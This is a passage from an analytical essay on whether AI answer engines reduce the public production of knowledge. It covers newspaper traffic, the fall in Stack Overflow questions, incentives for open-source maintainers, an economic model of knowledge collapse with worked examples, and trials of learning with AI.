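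The size of the audience may also matter to people who already edit. Khosravi and Yoganarasimhan cite a 2011 study by Michael Zhang and Feng Zhu of China's block on the Chinese edition of Wikipedia. Contributors outside the block could still edit as easily as before, but they wrote less. However, they had lost fellow editors as well as readers, whereas an answer engine takes away only readers and may still show what the editors wrote to millions of people. Whether that satisfies editors presumably depends on how much they want recognition rather than just to be useful.

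Wikipedia's rules also limit how much original knowledge could be lost. Its editors may not publish their own discoveries and must rely on what others have published, which they check, summarise and update. A shortage of editors would therefore let existing knowledge become outdated faster and make it harder to find, but it wouldn't directly stop anyone from discovering something new.

### Whether publishers are producing less

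A fall in visits matters to the paradox only if it leads publishers to produce less original work. The evidence on this is much weaker than the evidence on clicks.

*Strategic Response of News Publishers to Generative AI* uses job advertisements to see whether newspapers have cut back on journalists. It finds no sudden fall in advertisements for writers and editors after the release of ChatGPT, and their share of all newspaper job advertisements rose. But newspapers were posting fewer job advertisements of every kind, and the share can rise even if the number of journalists falls. If a newspaper hires half as many reporters and half as many accountants, the share doesn't change. Job advertisements also don't show how many people a newspaper has laid off.

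The same study finds no sign that the newspapers used AI to publish more text. The number of sections marked as articles in their pages' code fell by about 31% relative to leading retail sites, though the difference is not quite statistically significant after correcting for multiple comparisons. A redesign could also change that number without any change in reporting. Interactive features increased by 68% relative to the retailers, and software for advertising and tracking readers increased by 50%. Publishers may be adding things that a text answer can't reproduce, but they may also be trying to earn more from each remaining reader. These increases don't show whether the newspapers still do the same reporting, such as sending someone to council meetings.

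UCLA Anderson Review has collected several reports of cuts and closures. Business Insider laid off 21% of its staff after losing search traffic. Vox Media began selling parts of its business in May 2026 and blamed the "decimation of search traffic". At least three of the small online businesses that Google invited to a meeting for creators in October 2024 have since closed. These losses are real, but the publishers that failed are the ones that make the news, and some of them might have failed anyway. Falling traffic from other causes also hurt them.

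The strongest reason to expect less reporting is therefore still an inference. Overviews remove visits that were as good as the ones that remain, and those visits helped pay for reporting. How much reporting is lost depends on how strongly newspapers respond to revenue, which is the exponent in Stiglitz and Ventura-Bolet's model. None of these studies measures that response. Measuring it would require counting original stories, such as those based on council meetings attended or documents obtained, at newspapers that lost many visits to AI and at similar ones that lost few.

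## Stack Overflow: the fall in questions and its causes

Questions on Stack Overflow are easier to count than a newspaper's original stories. Programmers posted 207,204 questions in March 2014, the site's busiest month, and 969 in September 2026. The decline began years before ChatGPT, and many of the missing questions may have repeated ones that someone had already answered, so the fall may be weaker evidence of the paradox than it first appears.

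### How the site made private problems public

A programmer who can't fix a crash posts her code and the error message on Stack Overflow. Other programmers suggest fixes, readers vote on them, and she marks the one that worked. The page stays online, so others with the same problem can find the answer through a search engine. The site has accumulated about 24 million questions and 36 million answers, according to PPC Land. These posts have also been used to train AI. *Good Question!* (Wachs, Röseler and colleagues, 2026) notes that Stack Overflow and its sister sites supplied about 3.4 times as much text as Wikipedia to the Pile, a widely used collection for training language models.

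The person who asks a question gets the own-use reward, a working program. The people who answer don't have the problem themselves, so recognition matters more to them. Upvotes add to a public reputation score, which unlocks privileges such as editing other people's posts and can impress employers. Some also answer because they enjoy helping or want the practice.

Wachs and colleagues tested whether recognition makes users more likely to answer questions, in an experiment between June and October 2022, just before ChatGPT's release. They gave anonymous upvotes to randomly chosen questions and followed 22,856 users, including those who got no extra vote. Over the next four weeks, 18.4% of the users with extra votes answered somebody else's question, compared with 16.3% of the others. They also cite a separate experiment in which upvotes on people's answers increased their later answering by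 15%.

Part of the first effect came through other users. An upvote makes a question more visible and so more likely to be answered, and people who have received help seem more willing to give it. If many readers leave, then presumably the remaining questions attract fewer votes and answers, and some people who would have stayed lose interest too.

### Why published counts differ

The Stack Exchange Data Explorer, a public database of the site's posts, gives these figures:

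| Period | New questions | Average per month |
|---|---|---|
| March 2014 (busiest month) | 207,204 | 207,204 |
| 2016 (busiest year) | 2,183,926 | 181,994 |
| 2022 | 1,336,266 | 111,356 |
| 2023 | 788,512 | 65,709 |
| 2024 | 398,648 | 33,221 |
| 2025 | 108,981 | 9,082 |
| July 2026 | 1,442 | 1,442 |
| September 2026 | 969 | 969 |

The last figure comes from KIberblick's *Stack Overflow unter 1.000 Fragen im Monat* (2026) and the others from PPC Land. Users had asked 808 questions in October 2026 by the 24th, which suggests about 1,000 for the month.

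Published counts for the same month often differ. The database excludes deleted questions, so a month's total falls as moderators and users delete more of them. The total for July 2026 was 1,442 when counted in early August and 1,175 when counted in late October. Similarly, *The Decline of Online Knowledge Communities* (2026) gives 25,566 questions for December 2024, while PPC Land reports 17,938.

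Deletion doesn't explain every difference between the counts, because some later counts are higher. In August, PPC Land found 1,076 questions for June 2026, while KIberblick's later count was 1,705. Some figures also cover unfinished months, such as the 40 questions in PPC Land's data for August 2026. These differences don't change the overall trend. Older months have had longer to lose questions, so the true fall since 2014 is probably greater than the 99% in the counts.

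### The decline before ChatGPT

When OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, the site was receiving about 109,000 questions a month, little more than half its peak. Nearly half of the total drop in monthly questions since 2014 had already happened.

Strict moderation probably drove some people away. PPC Land cites research on 968 posts by new users, 49% of which met an obstacle such as closure, silence or unexplained downvotes. Experienced users often closed questions as duplicates, which kept the archive tidy for readers but gave beginners little reason to ask again.

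According to The Pragmatic Engineer's *Are LLMs making StackOverflow irrelevant?*, around 2020 programmers also began asking questions in groups on the messaging services Discord and Telegram, where asking was more relaxed. Stack Overflow's archive may have contributed to the fall too, since a programmer who finds an old answer doesn't need to ask a new question.

The volunteers who ran the site had meanwhile fallen out with the company that owned it. In *AI Didn't Start the Fire*, Wu, Ajmani and colleagues (2025) analysed 2,070 messages and 14 interviews about a strike by moderators and contributors in June 2023. The strike began after the company asked moderators to stop flagging AI-written posts, but the volunteers had complained for years that the company made decisions without them. Some moved to rival sites after the strike.

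These causes don't explain the speed of the later fall. Between 2016 and 2022, the number of questions fell by about 8% a year. At that rate, programmers would have posted about 1.05 million questions in 2025, nearly ten times as many as they did. Strict moderation may still have increased the effect of AI, because people who disliked the site were more willing to leave. KIberblick observes that an AI assistant answers in seconds and doesn't close questions as duplicates.

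### Estimates of ChatGPT's effect

The best-known estimate comes from del Rio-Chanona, Laurentsyeva and Wachs (2024), in *Large language models reduce public knowledge sharing on online Q&A platforms*. They compared weekly posts (questions and answers) on Stack Overflow with those on four similar sites between January 2022 and May 2023. Two served programmers in Russia and China, where OpenAI did not offer ChatGPT. The other two covered mathematics, which ChatGPT was bad at during that period.

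Relative to those sites, posts on Stack Overflow fell by an average of 15% in the six months after ChatGPT's release. The gap widened to about 25% by the end of April 2023. Questions alone fell by an average of 10%, though that estimate narrowly misses the usual standard for statistical significance.

Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues regard 25% as a lower bound, because some people on the comparison sites probably used ChatGPT too. This holds only if nothing else reduced posting on Stack Overflow alone during those months. Ibrahim and Zaki (2026), in *Informational Help-Seeking on Reddit Did Not Decline After ChatGPT*, object that the comparison can't rule out such a cause.

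Studies with other comparison groups also find a decline. Burtch, Lee and Chen (2024), in *The consequences of generative AI for online knowledge communities*, compared questions on the site's 50 most popular topics with questions in the same months a year earlier. According to del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, this comparison showed a fall of roughly 20% within 15 weeks. Burtch and colleagues also estimated that visits fell by 12%, or about a million people a day, relative to a combination of websites whose traffic had previously moved in the same way. Ibrahim and Zaki cite a study by Xue and colleagues that made comparisons within Stack Overflow and found an average fall of 14%. An earlier version of that study found a fall of 2.6%.

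Ibrahim and Zaki show how a long decline can look like an effect of AI. They examined six Reddit communities where people ask questions out of curiosity, such as one for simple explanations. After ChatGPT's release, posts in these communities fell 18% relative to those in hobby communities. But when Ibrahim and Zaki repeated the calculation for 66 dates before ChatGPT existed, the average fall was almost identical.

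Stack Overflow was also shrinking before ChatGPT, so the same error is possible there. Burtch and colleagues compared each month with the same month a year earlier, which removes seasonal changes but can't distinguish ChatGPT's effect from an old decline that was speeding up anyway. The results from Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues are less open to this objection because they were similar after allowing for each site's earlier trend. The change was also abrupt. Weekly posts had been falling by about 7,000 a year, then fell by about 20,000 in six months.

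Their estimate covers only the start of the collapse. They did not extend it because AI soon improved at mathematics and other models became available in Russia and China, so the comparison sites no longer showed what would have happened without AI. AI is still the most likely main cause of the later fall. Stack Overflow's *A look back before we look forward* (2026) reports that the share of developers using AI tools in the site's own surveys rose from 44% in 2023 to 79% in 2025. But these studies don't show exactly how much of the 99% fall AI caused.

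### Whether the site lost knowledge or repetition

The public would have lost little if AI had replaced only questions that Stack Overflow had already answered. Neha Sharma and Simin Li tested whether this was the case using about 9.3 million questions from 2018 to 2023, in a working paper described by Knowledge at Wharton. Users tag each question with the languages and tools involved, and Sharma and Li called a question novel if its tags had never appeared together before.

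In the months after ChatGPT's release, questions on existing topics fell by 13.4%, or about 10,700 a month, while novel questions rose by 3.9%, or about 1,700 a month. By the seventh month, novel questions made up 40.9% of the total, the highest share since at least 2020. Sharma concludes that "the space that remains is where problems haven't been solved before."

Tags are a rough guide to novelty. A beginner's trivial question can combine two tags for the first time, and a puzzling new fault in a popular library may carry the same tags as many older posts. The larger problem with Sharma's conclusion is that the number of novel questions later fell too. Her figures imply about 43,000 of them a month before ChatGPT. In September 2026 the site received 969 questions of any kind, so even if all of them were novel, the monthly number of novel questions had fallen by about 98%.

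Other evidence on the early months is mixed. Burtch and colleagues found that questions contained more long words, which they use as a sign of complexity. *Programming Language Co-Usage Patterns on Stack Overflow* (2026) cites research by Gallea that found questions were more complex and better documented after ChatGPT. But del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found no significant change in the votes that posts received, which should have changed if mainly bad posts had disappeared. They also cite an estimate that only 3% of posts were duplicates, but a question can be routine without being an exact duplicate, so this doesn't show that the other 97% added much.

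The two studies also disagree about who stopped posting. Burtch and colleagues found that the average age of accounts asking questions rose, which suggests that newer users left. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that first-time posters wrote only 8% less, while people with between 1 and 100 earlier posts wrote over a fifth less and those with more than 100 wrote about 15% less. Part of the conflict may come from measuring experience by account age in the first study and by number of earlier posts in the second, since someone with a ten-year-old account who has never posted would count as established by the first measure but new by the second.

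### Whether the experts left

Experts matter out of proportion to their numbers, because most other users can't answer the questions that AI can't. The News International's *AI is driving experts away from online communities, research finds* (2026) describes research by Kenny Ching at the University of Auckland, who followed 24,304 contributors for 17 months. He found that users with high reputations withdrew at an accelerating rate.

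The number of questions with an answer that the asker had accepted fell by 26% after ChatGPT's release, according to *LLMs and Stack Overflow Discussions* (2024). But fewer questions would mean fewer accepted answers even if every expert had stayed. Stronger evidence that experts withdrew comes from del Rio-Chanona and colleagues, who found that experienced users reduced their answers more than their questions. They suggest that with fewer people on the site, an answer brought less recognition.

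Contributors also complained to Wu and colleagues about losing credit when AI passes on their answers. But they had other complaints about the company, so the experts who left may not have left because of AI.

### Where programmers went instead

Programmers do not seem to have moved their questions from Stack Overflow to Reddit in large numbers. Burtch and colleagues found no effect of ChatGPT on posting in Reddit's developer communities, where posting should have risen if many programmers had moved there. They suggest that stronger social ties protected these communities from a decline.

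Ibrahim and Zaki studied 26 communities outside programming that offer practical advice on matters such as law, personal finance and technical support. They compared December 2022 to May 2023 with the same period before ChatGPT. Posts rose by 5.1% relative to hobby communities, and the margin of error excludes a fall of more than 3.4%. They also checked whether AI-written posts were hiding a loss of human ones. By 2024 and 2025, the share of AI-written posts had risen only two or three percentage points more in the advice communities than in the hobby ones.

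AI answers can even bring people to a forum. Zhang, Cui and Zhang (2026), in *The Impact of AI Search on the Online Content Ecosystem*, studied about 105,000 Reddit communities from January 2024 to July 2025. The comparison group was communities with sexual content, which Google's rules keep out of AI Overviews. After Google extended Overviews to six more countries in August 2024, daily comments in the other communities rose by 12.0% relative to that group. The number of new posts didn't clearly change. The comparison is awkward because anything else that changed interest in sexual content would distort the result.

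The increase was 2.3 times as large in communities built around opinions and experiences as in those built around facts. Someone who asks what living in Paris is like may read the summary and then want to join the discussion, whereas someone looking for a printer setting is done once she finds it. Google's AI Mode, which lets people ask follow-up questions, largely removed the extra gain for the experience-based communities. Stack Overflow's questions are mostly factual, so Reddit's resilience gives little reason to expect the same of Stack Overflow.

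Some questions may also have moved to GitHub, where programmers store code and discuss faults in it. Jiang (2026), in *Coding Alone?*, followed about 38,000 freelance developers there from 2019 to 2025. Until mid-2022, in quarters when developers wrote more code, they usually also commented more on other people's projects, reviewed more code and mentioned more colleagues. This link then weakened by about 44%, most of all for activities that AI can readily replace, such as asking for information and tracking down faults.

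This is hard to reconcile with a simple move from Stack Overflow to GitHub, but it doesn't prove that public discussion on GitHub fell. The link would also weaken if AI let developers write twice as much code while commenting as often as before. Among 237 developers who answered a survey, however, the change followed the date when each said they had adopted AI, which makes a coincidence of timing less likely.

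Much of the activity has moved into private conversations. In Stack Overflow's *The results of the 2026 Developer Survey are here!* (2026), 70% of respondents asked AI for answers. About 64% visited the site less for simple questions, while 16% visited more to check the sources of AI answers. For specific answers, respondents turned to colleagues (72%), the code (63%) and documentation (60%). The survey probably misses many people who have left the site, so the true shift may be larger.

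The company responded to news of its decline by saying that critics "confuse a change in how people access knowledge with the disappearance of the knowledge", in a post quoted in Slashdot's *Stack Overflow* (2026). That is a fair defence of the existing archive, which AI companies still use, but it doesn't address the solutions that have since stayed in private chats, where other programmers can't find them.

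### Software released after the forum emptied

If AI depends on forums, its answers should be worse for tools released after people stopped posting. A chatbot trained on the old archive has ten years of complaints about an established library to draw on, but almost none about a new one.

Early evidence fits the first half of this prediction. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues found that posts fell more for programming languages with more projects on GitHub (correlation −0.45), and Burtch and colleagues found a similar pattern. ChatGPT apparently replaced the forum most where it had been trained on the most public material, and people continued to ask each other about less common tools. But these results date from 2023, before AI systems could routinely look things up and run code.

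Coding systems have since become much better even though the number of new questions has fallen almost to zero, so their overall progress did not require a busy forum. They may still be weaker with new tools. Most programming uses older ones, so a weakness with the newest few could easily go unnoticed in average performance.

A cleaner test would use equally difficult faults in similarly popular libraries, with some libraries released before 2022 and others after 2024. AI systems would first try to fix the faults from memory, then try again with the documentation, the source code and the ability to run code. A gap between the older and newer libraries in the first round would show that training data matters. If the gap closed in the second round, the loss of the forum would do little harm to AI's answers.

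There are good reasons to expect the gap to narrow. Documentation reaches AI systems quickly. According to PPC Land, Google offers them about 40 million documents through a service that refreshes its index every 24 hours. An AI agent can also run experiments and, if the software is open source, read its code. To find the cause of the time-zone fault, an agent could install both libraries, give them the same date and compare the results. This would be original research, and it would take the agent minutes instead of an afternoon.

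Programming is unusually well suited to this because a computer can check whether a fix works. So AI may have replaced much of the work of answering questions, even if it has also removed most of the reward for doing it.

An agent is a weaker replacement when the fault depends on something it can't reproduce, such as a customer's private network, unusual hardware or a cloud service whose code is secret. Burtch and colleagues found little effect on questions about tools such as Amazon Web Services and Microsoft Azure, and thought this was because the answers depended on context that ChatGPT lacked. In the 2026 survey, 61% of those who developed with AI used it for debugging, but only 20% used it to deploy, operate or troubleshoot live systems. Caution may explain part of that difference, since a mistake on a live system can be expensive.

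Experience gained over time is also hard for AI to reproduce. A forum answer had a date, and a comment below it might warn that it no longer worked from version 3 onwards. KIberblick points out that an AI agent's answer has no date or later comments. Although an agent can test a fix today, it can't find out what a team will regret about it after two years of use.

AI companies can learn some of this from their users. When a programmer tells a chatbot that its fix failed, the company gets much the same information as a critical comment on Stack Overflow would provide. It can use this feedback to improve its next model but has no obligation to publish it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues warn that this gives established AI companies an advantage over new competitors, which could once have trained on the same public posts. Stack Overflow is testing a service where AI agents share solutions and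 verify each other's. If it works, some of these private discoveries could become public.

### Why programmers publish open-source software

Documentation and source code can replace the forum only if people keep publishing them. The maintainers of open-source software often work for little or no pay. Their rewards include a tool they need themselves, a reputation, donations, and customers who find their paid products while reading the documentation.

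In *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source*, Koren, Békés and colleagues (2026) model what happens when AI comes between the maintainers and users of open-source software. In vibe coding, a person describes the program she wants, and an AI agent chooses open-source components and writes it. She may never visit a component's website, report a fault or learn who made it. In the model, developers decide whether to create and share components of varying quality, and users choose whether to use them directly or through AI.

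In this model, AI raises productivity by making software cheaper to build from existing components, but it also reduces the contact with users that rewards maintainers. If maintainers earn their return only through that contact, wider use of AI reduces the number and quality of shared components. People can then be worse off even though AI has made each of them more productive.

This is close to the newspaper's problem, since more people use the work while fewer visit its producer. But the result depends on the assumption about how maintainers are rewarded. Some earn a salary from companies that need their software, and others write a library mainly for their own use. In the second case, the library is no less useful to its author when AI agents use it too.

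A loss of income is more likely to stop an author from publishing a library than from writing it. Suppose a library costs its author 300 to write and is worth 400 in her own work. Publishing it with documentation and support costs another 200 and brings in 250 from donations and customers. If AI agents reduce that income to 100, she still writes the library but doesn't publish it. However, AI could also help her write the documentation and answer users' questions. If that cut the cost of publishing below 100, she would still publish the library.

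## Private study: AI advice and the shared stock of knowledge

When an author keeps her library to herself, less knowledge reaches the public. AI can also have this effect at an earlier stage, by making it unnecessary for people to learn something. Daron Acemoglu, Dingwen Kong and Asuman Ozdaglar model this possibility in *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse*, a working paper from February 2026. The AI in their model gives people good advice about their own decisions and takes nothing from the shared stock of knowledge. The stock can still shrink, in some cases to zero, because people who get good advice study less.

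### How the model works

Suppose a woman is deciding how to invest her savings. She needs general knowledge, such as how shares and bonds behave, and knowledge of her own situation, such as when she will need the money. Studying helps with both. It also adds a little to what other people know, for instance when she explains bonds to a friend or corrects a mistake in an online guide. Nobody pays her for this, so she studies only as much as her own decision justifies.

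The model treats both kinds of knowledge as estimates and measures their quality by precision, which is 1 divided by the variance of the error. An estimate counts as right if it falls within one unit of the truth. For an estimate with precision p, the probability of that is

G(p) = 2Φ(√p) − 1

where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. An estimate with a precision of 1 is right 68% of the time, and one with a precision of 4 is right 95% of the time.

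The stock of general knowledge, X, is the precision of an estimate that everyone in a community shares. The precision of what the saver knows about her own situation is

1/σ² + λ_I × e + τ

Here σ² measures how much people's situations vary, so 1/σ² measures how much she knows about her own situation before she studies. Her effort is e, each unit of effort adds λ_I to what she knows about her situation, and τ is the precision of the AI's advice.

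Effort costs her e^α/α. Since α is greater than 1, each extra hour is harder than the last. She studies until the benefit of a little more effort equals its cost:

B × G(X) × λ_I × g(1/σ² + λ_I × e + τ) = e^(α−1)

B (Δ_X in the paper) is what she gains from getting her own situation right as well as the general facts. The function g is the slope of G, which measures how much a little more precision improves her chance of being right. This slope falls as precision rises, so better AI advice leads her to study less. A larger shared stock leads her to study more because, by assumption, knowing her own situation is worth nothing if she is wrong about investments in general.

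Her effort and everyone else's determine the next period's stock, X′:

1/X′ = 1/(X + λ_G × I × e) + Σ²

I is the size of the community that shares its knowledge, λ_G is how much a unit of effort adds to the stock, and Σ² is staleness, or how much the general facts drift each period. Even a community that knew everything today would have a stock of only 1/Σ² tomorrow. Each period, a new generation inherits the stock and has no reason to build it up for the next.

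### A worked example

Let B, λ_I, λ_G and σ² all equal 1, with α = 2, Σ² = 0.1 and I = 10. These numbers are illustrative and don't describe any real community. Welfare is then the chance of getting both parts right, minus the cost of studying. Solving the two equations gives these results:

| Precision of AI advice (τ) | Welfare when the AI arrives | Long-run effort (e) | Long-run stock (X) | Long-run welfare |
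|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (no AI) | 0.66 | 0.19 | 3.51 | 0.66 |
| 1 | 0.80 | 0.09 | 2.54 | 0.75 |
| 1.5 | 0.83 | 0.06 | 2.16 | 0.76 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.01 | 0.94 | 0.65 |
| 8 | 0.94 | 0.0005 | 0.23 | 0.37 |

Without AI, people are right about the general facts 94% of the time and about their own situation 72% of the time. Advice with a precision of 4 immediately raises their accuracy about their own situation to 97%, and welfare rises to 0.92. But people now study less than a tenth as much, which is too little to replace the knowledge that becomes outdated. The shared stock of knowledge shrinks until they are right about the general facts only 67% of the time, and welfare falls to 0.65, slightly below its level without AI.

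The fall is slow. Nearly twenty generations are better off with the AI than they would have been without it.

Long-run welfare is highest when τ is about 1.5. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar prove that, under a mild condition on σ², welfare has at most one peak. Once advice is good, further improvement adds little to a person's chance of being right about her own situation. Meanwhile, the shared stock of knowledge is shrinking, and each further loss lowers welfare more than the last.

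### When the stock can collapse

The stock in this example never reaches zero. Whether it can reach zero depends on the elasticity of effort, 1/(α − 1), which is the percentage by which people cut their effort when its marginal reward falls by 1%. The elasticity is 1 in the example. If it is below 4, any community that starts with some general knowledge ends up at the same positive stock. More accurate AI lowers that stock but doesn't create a tipping point.

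If the elasticity is above 4, a collapse of the shared stock of knowledge to zero is a stable outcome. As long as the AI's accuracy, τ, is below a certain threshold, there is also a stable outcome with a high stock, and a tipping point between the two. More accurate AI lowers the high stock and raises the tipping point until they meet at the threshold. Above the threshold, the stock falls to zero whatever its starting level.

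The threshold of 4 comes from comparing the effort people choose with the effort needed to maintain a very small stock. If such a stock halves, maintaining it takes only a quarter of the previous effort. People with an elasticity of 1 reduce their effort to 71% of its previous level, so the stock recovers. People with an elasticity of 5 reduce it to 18%, so the stock keeps shrinking. The exact threshold depends on the bell curves and on counting each estimate as simply right or wrong. It is also higher if halving people's effort reduces their contribution to the stock by less than half.

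For an example of collapse, suppose α is 1.2 (an elasticity of 5) and the community's size is 2,000. Without AI, the high stock is 2.66 and the tipping point is 0.04. Raising τ to only 0.1 lowers the high stock to 1.71 and raises the tipping point to 0.11. The two meet at about 0.57 when τ reaches 0.18, and even a tiny further improvement in the advice then eventually takes the stock from 0.57 to zero.

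### How this differs from the stock market

The AI in this model gives the saver information about her own situation, which nobody else was studying. It therefore doesn't give away other people's findings, as the share price does in Grossman and Stiglitz's market. People also shared general knowledge freely before the AI arrived, so a rule that stopped AI companies from copying other people's work would change nothing in the basic model. Better answers do reduce the production of general knowledge, which is separate from the knowledge about the saver's situation that the answers contain.

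Studying also becomes less worthwhile in the model as the stock of general knowledge shrinks. The model therefore lacks the correction found in financial markets, where analysts return when research falls.

Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar say that AI systems need human knowledge as an input, but their equations hold τ constant however small the stock of knowledge becomes. If τ started at 4 in the worked example and then fell in proportion to the stock, X would settle at 1.8 instead of 0.94, and long-run welfare would be about 0.76 instead of 0.65. As the advice got worse, people would return to private study soon enough to prevent most of the loss.

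### Knowledge from other sources

The basic model assumes that only human effort adds to general knowledge. In one extension, AI systems also add a fixed amount each period through synthetic data. The stock of general knowledge then cannot fall to zero, although more accurate advice still reduces it. Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar consider this extension realistic where a computer can check the results, as in games and formal proofs, but less so where checking is slow or expensive.

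Their conclusion about the stock holds, but the argument against accurate advice may fail. Suppose AI adds 0.5 in each period of the worked example, about a quarter of what people contributed before it arrived. Long-run welfare at τ = 4 is then 0.84, compared with 0.66 without AI, and it stays at about that level however accurate the advice becomes.

AI might also help people pool what they learn. Another extension models this by letting the effective size of the community grow exponentially with τ, at rate η. The stock still approaches zero as advice becomes extremely accurate, unless η is at least half the elasticity of effort. In the worked example, pooling would have to become about 14 times as effective to keep the stock at 3.51 when τ rises to 4.

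Pooling knowledge through AI has its own risks, because people learn from the AI while it learns from them. *How AI Aggregation Affects Knowledge* (Acemoglu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) models this loop. In the model, if the AI updates too quickly, no way of weighting its training data reliably improves what people believe. Systems that each learn from one topic or group do reliably improve beliefs, and replacing them with a single global system makes people worse informed about at least one thing.

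Another objection is that some people produce general knowledge on purpose. Robbins, in *Your LLM needs a grandmother*, points out that everyone in the model is a learner of the same age with the same motives. Evolutionary anthropologists explain long human lives partly by the help that older women give to younger relatives. Robbins argues that experienced people similarly maintain and pass on knowledge for the sake of dependants, apprentices or their reputation, and that AI advice doesn't remove those reasons. Their contribution would enter the equation as synthetic data does, and would also rule out a stock of zero.

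The mathematics is right, but the contribution from experienced investors may not stay constant. The experienced investors of 2060 are beginners today, and if AI advice keeps them from studying, they will have less to pass on. Older generations can delay the decline, but preventing it requires some young people to keep learning for reasons that AI doesn't affect.

Only a few people may need to keep studying. Doctors have to train for years whatever AI can do, and Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar cite such requirements as a reason effort may be less elastic in medicine. If 9% of people in the worked example kept studying as much as they did before AI, long-run welfare at τ = 4 would be about 0.76, the same as with the best possible level of accuracy. The model's pessimistic result therefore depends heavily on the assumption that everyone responds to AI in the same way.

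### The missing measurement

Nobody knows whether real people's effort is elastic enough to cause collapse. Kallel and El Louadi (2026), in *The tragedy of the cognitive commons*, make this one of five objections to the model. They propose measuring the elasticity by following firms that adopt AI assistants at different times and counting employees' public contributions, such as documentation. However, they define elasticity as how strongly effort responds to AI accuracy, while the threshold of 4 applies to how strongly effort responds to its reward. Their study would show whether public contributions fall, but not directly whether a community is at risk of collapse.

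They also object that the model has a fixed list of kinds of knowledge, whereas AI may make some general knowledge less important while creating a need for new skills, such as judging an AI system's output. They point to earlier false alarms, beginning with Socrates' warning that writing would make people forgetful, but concede that AI differs from writing because it can replace reasoning as well as memory. The precedents also mostly concern harm to the individual, whereas the saver in the model makes a better decision at first and the harm comes later, to other people.

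The strongest objection is that people might spend the time they save learning about something on which AI gives poor advice, and share what they find. The model leaves this out because it gives people only one thing to study. Kallel and El Louadi say that the mechanism would fail if people regularly moved their effort to work that adds more to public knowledge.

### Experiments on learning with AI

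Experiments can test whether people learn less when AI helps them, which is one part of the argument. *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (Contractor and Reyes, 2026) combined 14 randomized trials in which students learned with or without AI and then took a test without it. On average, students who had used AI scored 0.19 standard deviations higher, enough to move a student from the 50th percentile to about the 58th. But results vary widely, and much seems to depend on whether the AI gives the answer or helps the student find it.

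One of the 14 trials, by Bastani and colleagues, studied 839 secondary-school students in Turkey practising mathematics. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (2026) reports that students with ordinary GPT-4 did 48% better in practice but 17% worse on a later exam without it, a loss of 0.19 standard deviations. A version of GPT-4 instructed to withhold direct answers left exam scores almost unchanged (−0.01 standard deviations).

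In *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance*, Liu, Christian and colleagues (2026) found a similar loss among American adults doing fractions. Their assistant, GPT-5, had the solution to each problem in advance, so it resembles the very accurate advice in the model. In their first experiment, with 305 people in the final analysis, those who had used AI solved 57% of the last three problems without it, compared with 74% for people who had never had it. The true gap may be smaller, because they excluded people who solved too few of the early problems, and AI helped weaker participants avoid exclusion.

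The second experiment avoided this by testing everyone before the AI appeared. The gap was smaller among its 585 participants, with AI users solving 71% of the final problems and the others 77%, a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. AI users also skipped slightly more problems, but that difference could easily be chance. The 61% of AI users who said they had mainly asked for answers solved 65% of the final problems, while those who had asked for hints or explanations solved 76%, about as many as people without AI. They chose how to use the AI, so part of that difference may reflect who they were, although the groups had done about equally well on the first test. Nobody earned more for a correct answer, and people with more at stake might have tried harder.

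Adults who use AI while learning for work can also learn less. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (Aouad, Lykouris and Zhong, 2026) describes a randomized trial by Shen and Tamkin in which software developers learned an unfamiliar Python library. Those with AI were not measurably more productive, and they scored 17% lower on a later test of concepts, reading code and debugging. Developers who asked the AI conceptual questions or adapted its suggestions themselves kept more of what they learned.

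Several recent trials find gains instead. Contractor and Reyes gave 211 American undergraduates 35 minutes to study a technical topic and write an essay about it, and let about half of them use AI. The AI group scored 0.28 standard deviations higher on a test immediately afterwards. Some students broke the rules on that test, and excluding those who admitted it reduces the gain to 0.15. Nobody broke the rules on a second test a week later. The AI group was still 0.21 ahead, though this falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

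Most of the AI users in that experiment asked for explanations. The 9% who simply had AI do the work wrote much better essays than the control group at first, but a week later, without AI, they no longer did.

*Instructor-designed AI improves learning in a randomized trial across 19 universities* (Li, Bray and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest trial, which covered 7,200 students in 55 classes. Instructors designed their own AI tools, such as tutors that ask questions and simulated clients for students to interview. Exam results improved by about 0.3 standard deviations in classes that introduced the tools right away, compared with classes that waited a term. Students took these exams without AI. The trial found no change in how actively students took part in their courses, but its measures of participation were rough and varied between classes.

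*Evaluating AI Tutoring at the Speed of Innovation* (2026) reports a similar gain of 0.33 standard deviations for British students who used an AI tutor instead of their usual science revision. 644 of the 929 students who started took the final test, and more dropped out of the group without the tutor, so the two groups may no longer have been comparable.

In other trials, people did better work with AI but did not learn more. *Supporting or Replacing Students' Reasoning?* (2026) describes a course on mathematical proofs in which 75 students got an AI system earlier than 78 others. The group with earlier access scored 2.56 points higher on homework but did no better on the next exam, averaging 70 compared with 72. In *Human-AI Conversational Behaviors Predict Unassisted Task Performance* (2026), 111 people with AI outperformed 100 without it, but had no reliable advantage once the AI was removed.

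### Whether people study less

Better test results don't rule out a fall in effort. Contractor and Reyes fixed the study time at 35 minutes in a laboratory where participants had little else to do, so their experiment measures how much people learn per hour, not how many hours they choose to study. The saver at home, by contrast, can stop once she has her answer.

Evidence from ordinary study is less favourable to AI. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* uses millions of records from a commercial mathematics platform, covering nearly three years after ChatGPT's release. It compares problems that AI could solve more or less easily, and compares supervised with unsupervised work. It concludes that AI reduced both the time students spent and how much they learned. Contractor and Reyes cite a study of Chinese secondary-school students by Strömberg and colleagues, which found that AI mainly harmed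 those who finished their homework fastest. AI users did just as well in exams as other students if they spent as long on their homework.

Losing a skill also hurts the learner, which the model of knowledge collapse leaves out. The model assumes that people correctly judge what the AI is worth to them, but in Contractor and Reyes's experiment, students who had not been allowed AI thought it would have raised their score a week later by about 25 percentage points, when the real gain was about 4. Aouad and colleagues show that better AI can make people less productive in the long run even if they share no knowledge, because they put in less effort and so build less skill. The experiments that find harm fit this private loss more directly than a loss of shared knowledge.

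None of these experiments measures what learners pass on to others. A student who works out 5/6 − 1/3 adds nothing to the stock of general knowledge, because the answer is already in the textbook. Her practice adds to it only if it later helps her notice or explain something other people don't know. A test of the model would have to follow people for longer and count such contributions. It would also have to vary the AI's accuracy, since the model predicts that better advice leads to less study.

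### Making AI less accurate on purpose

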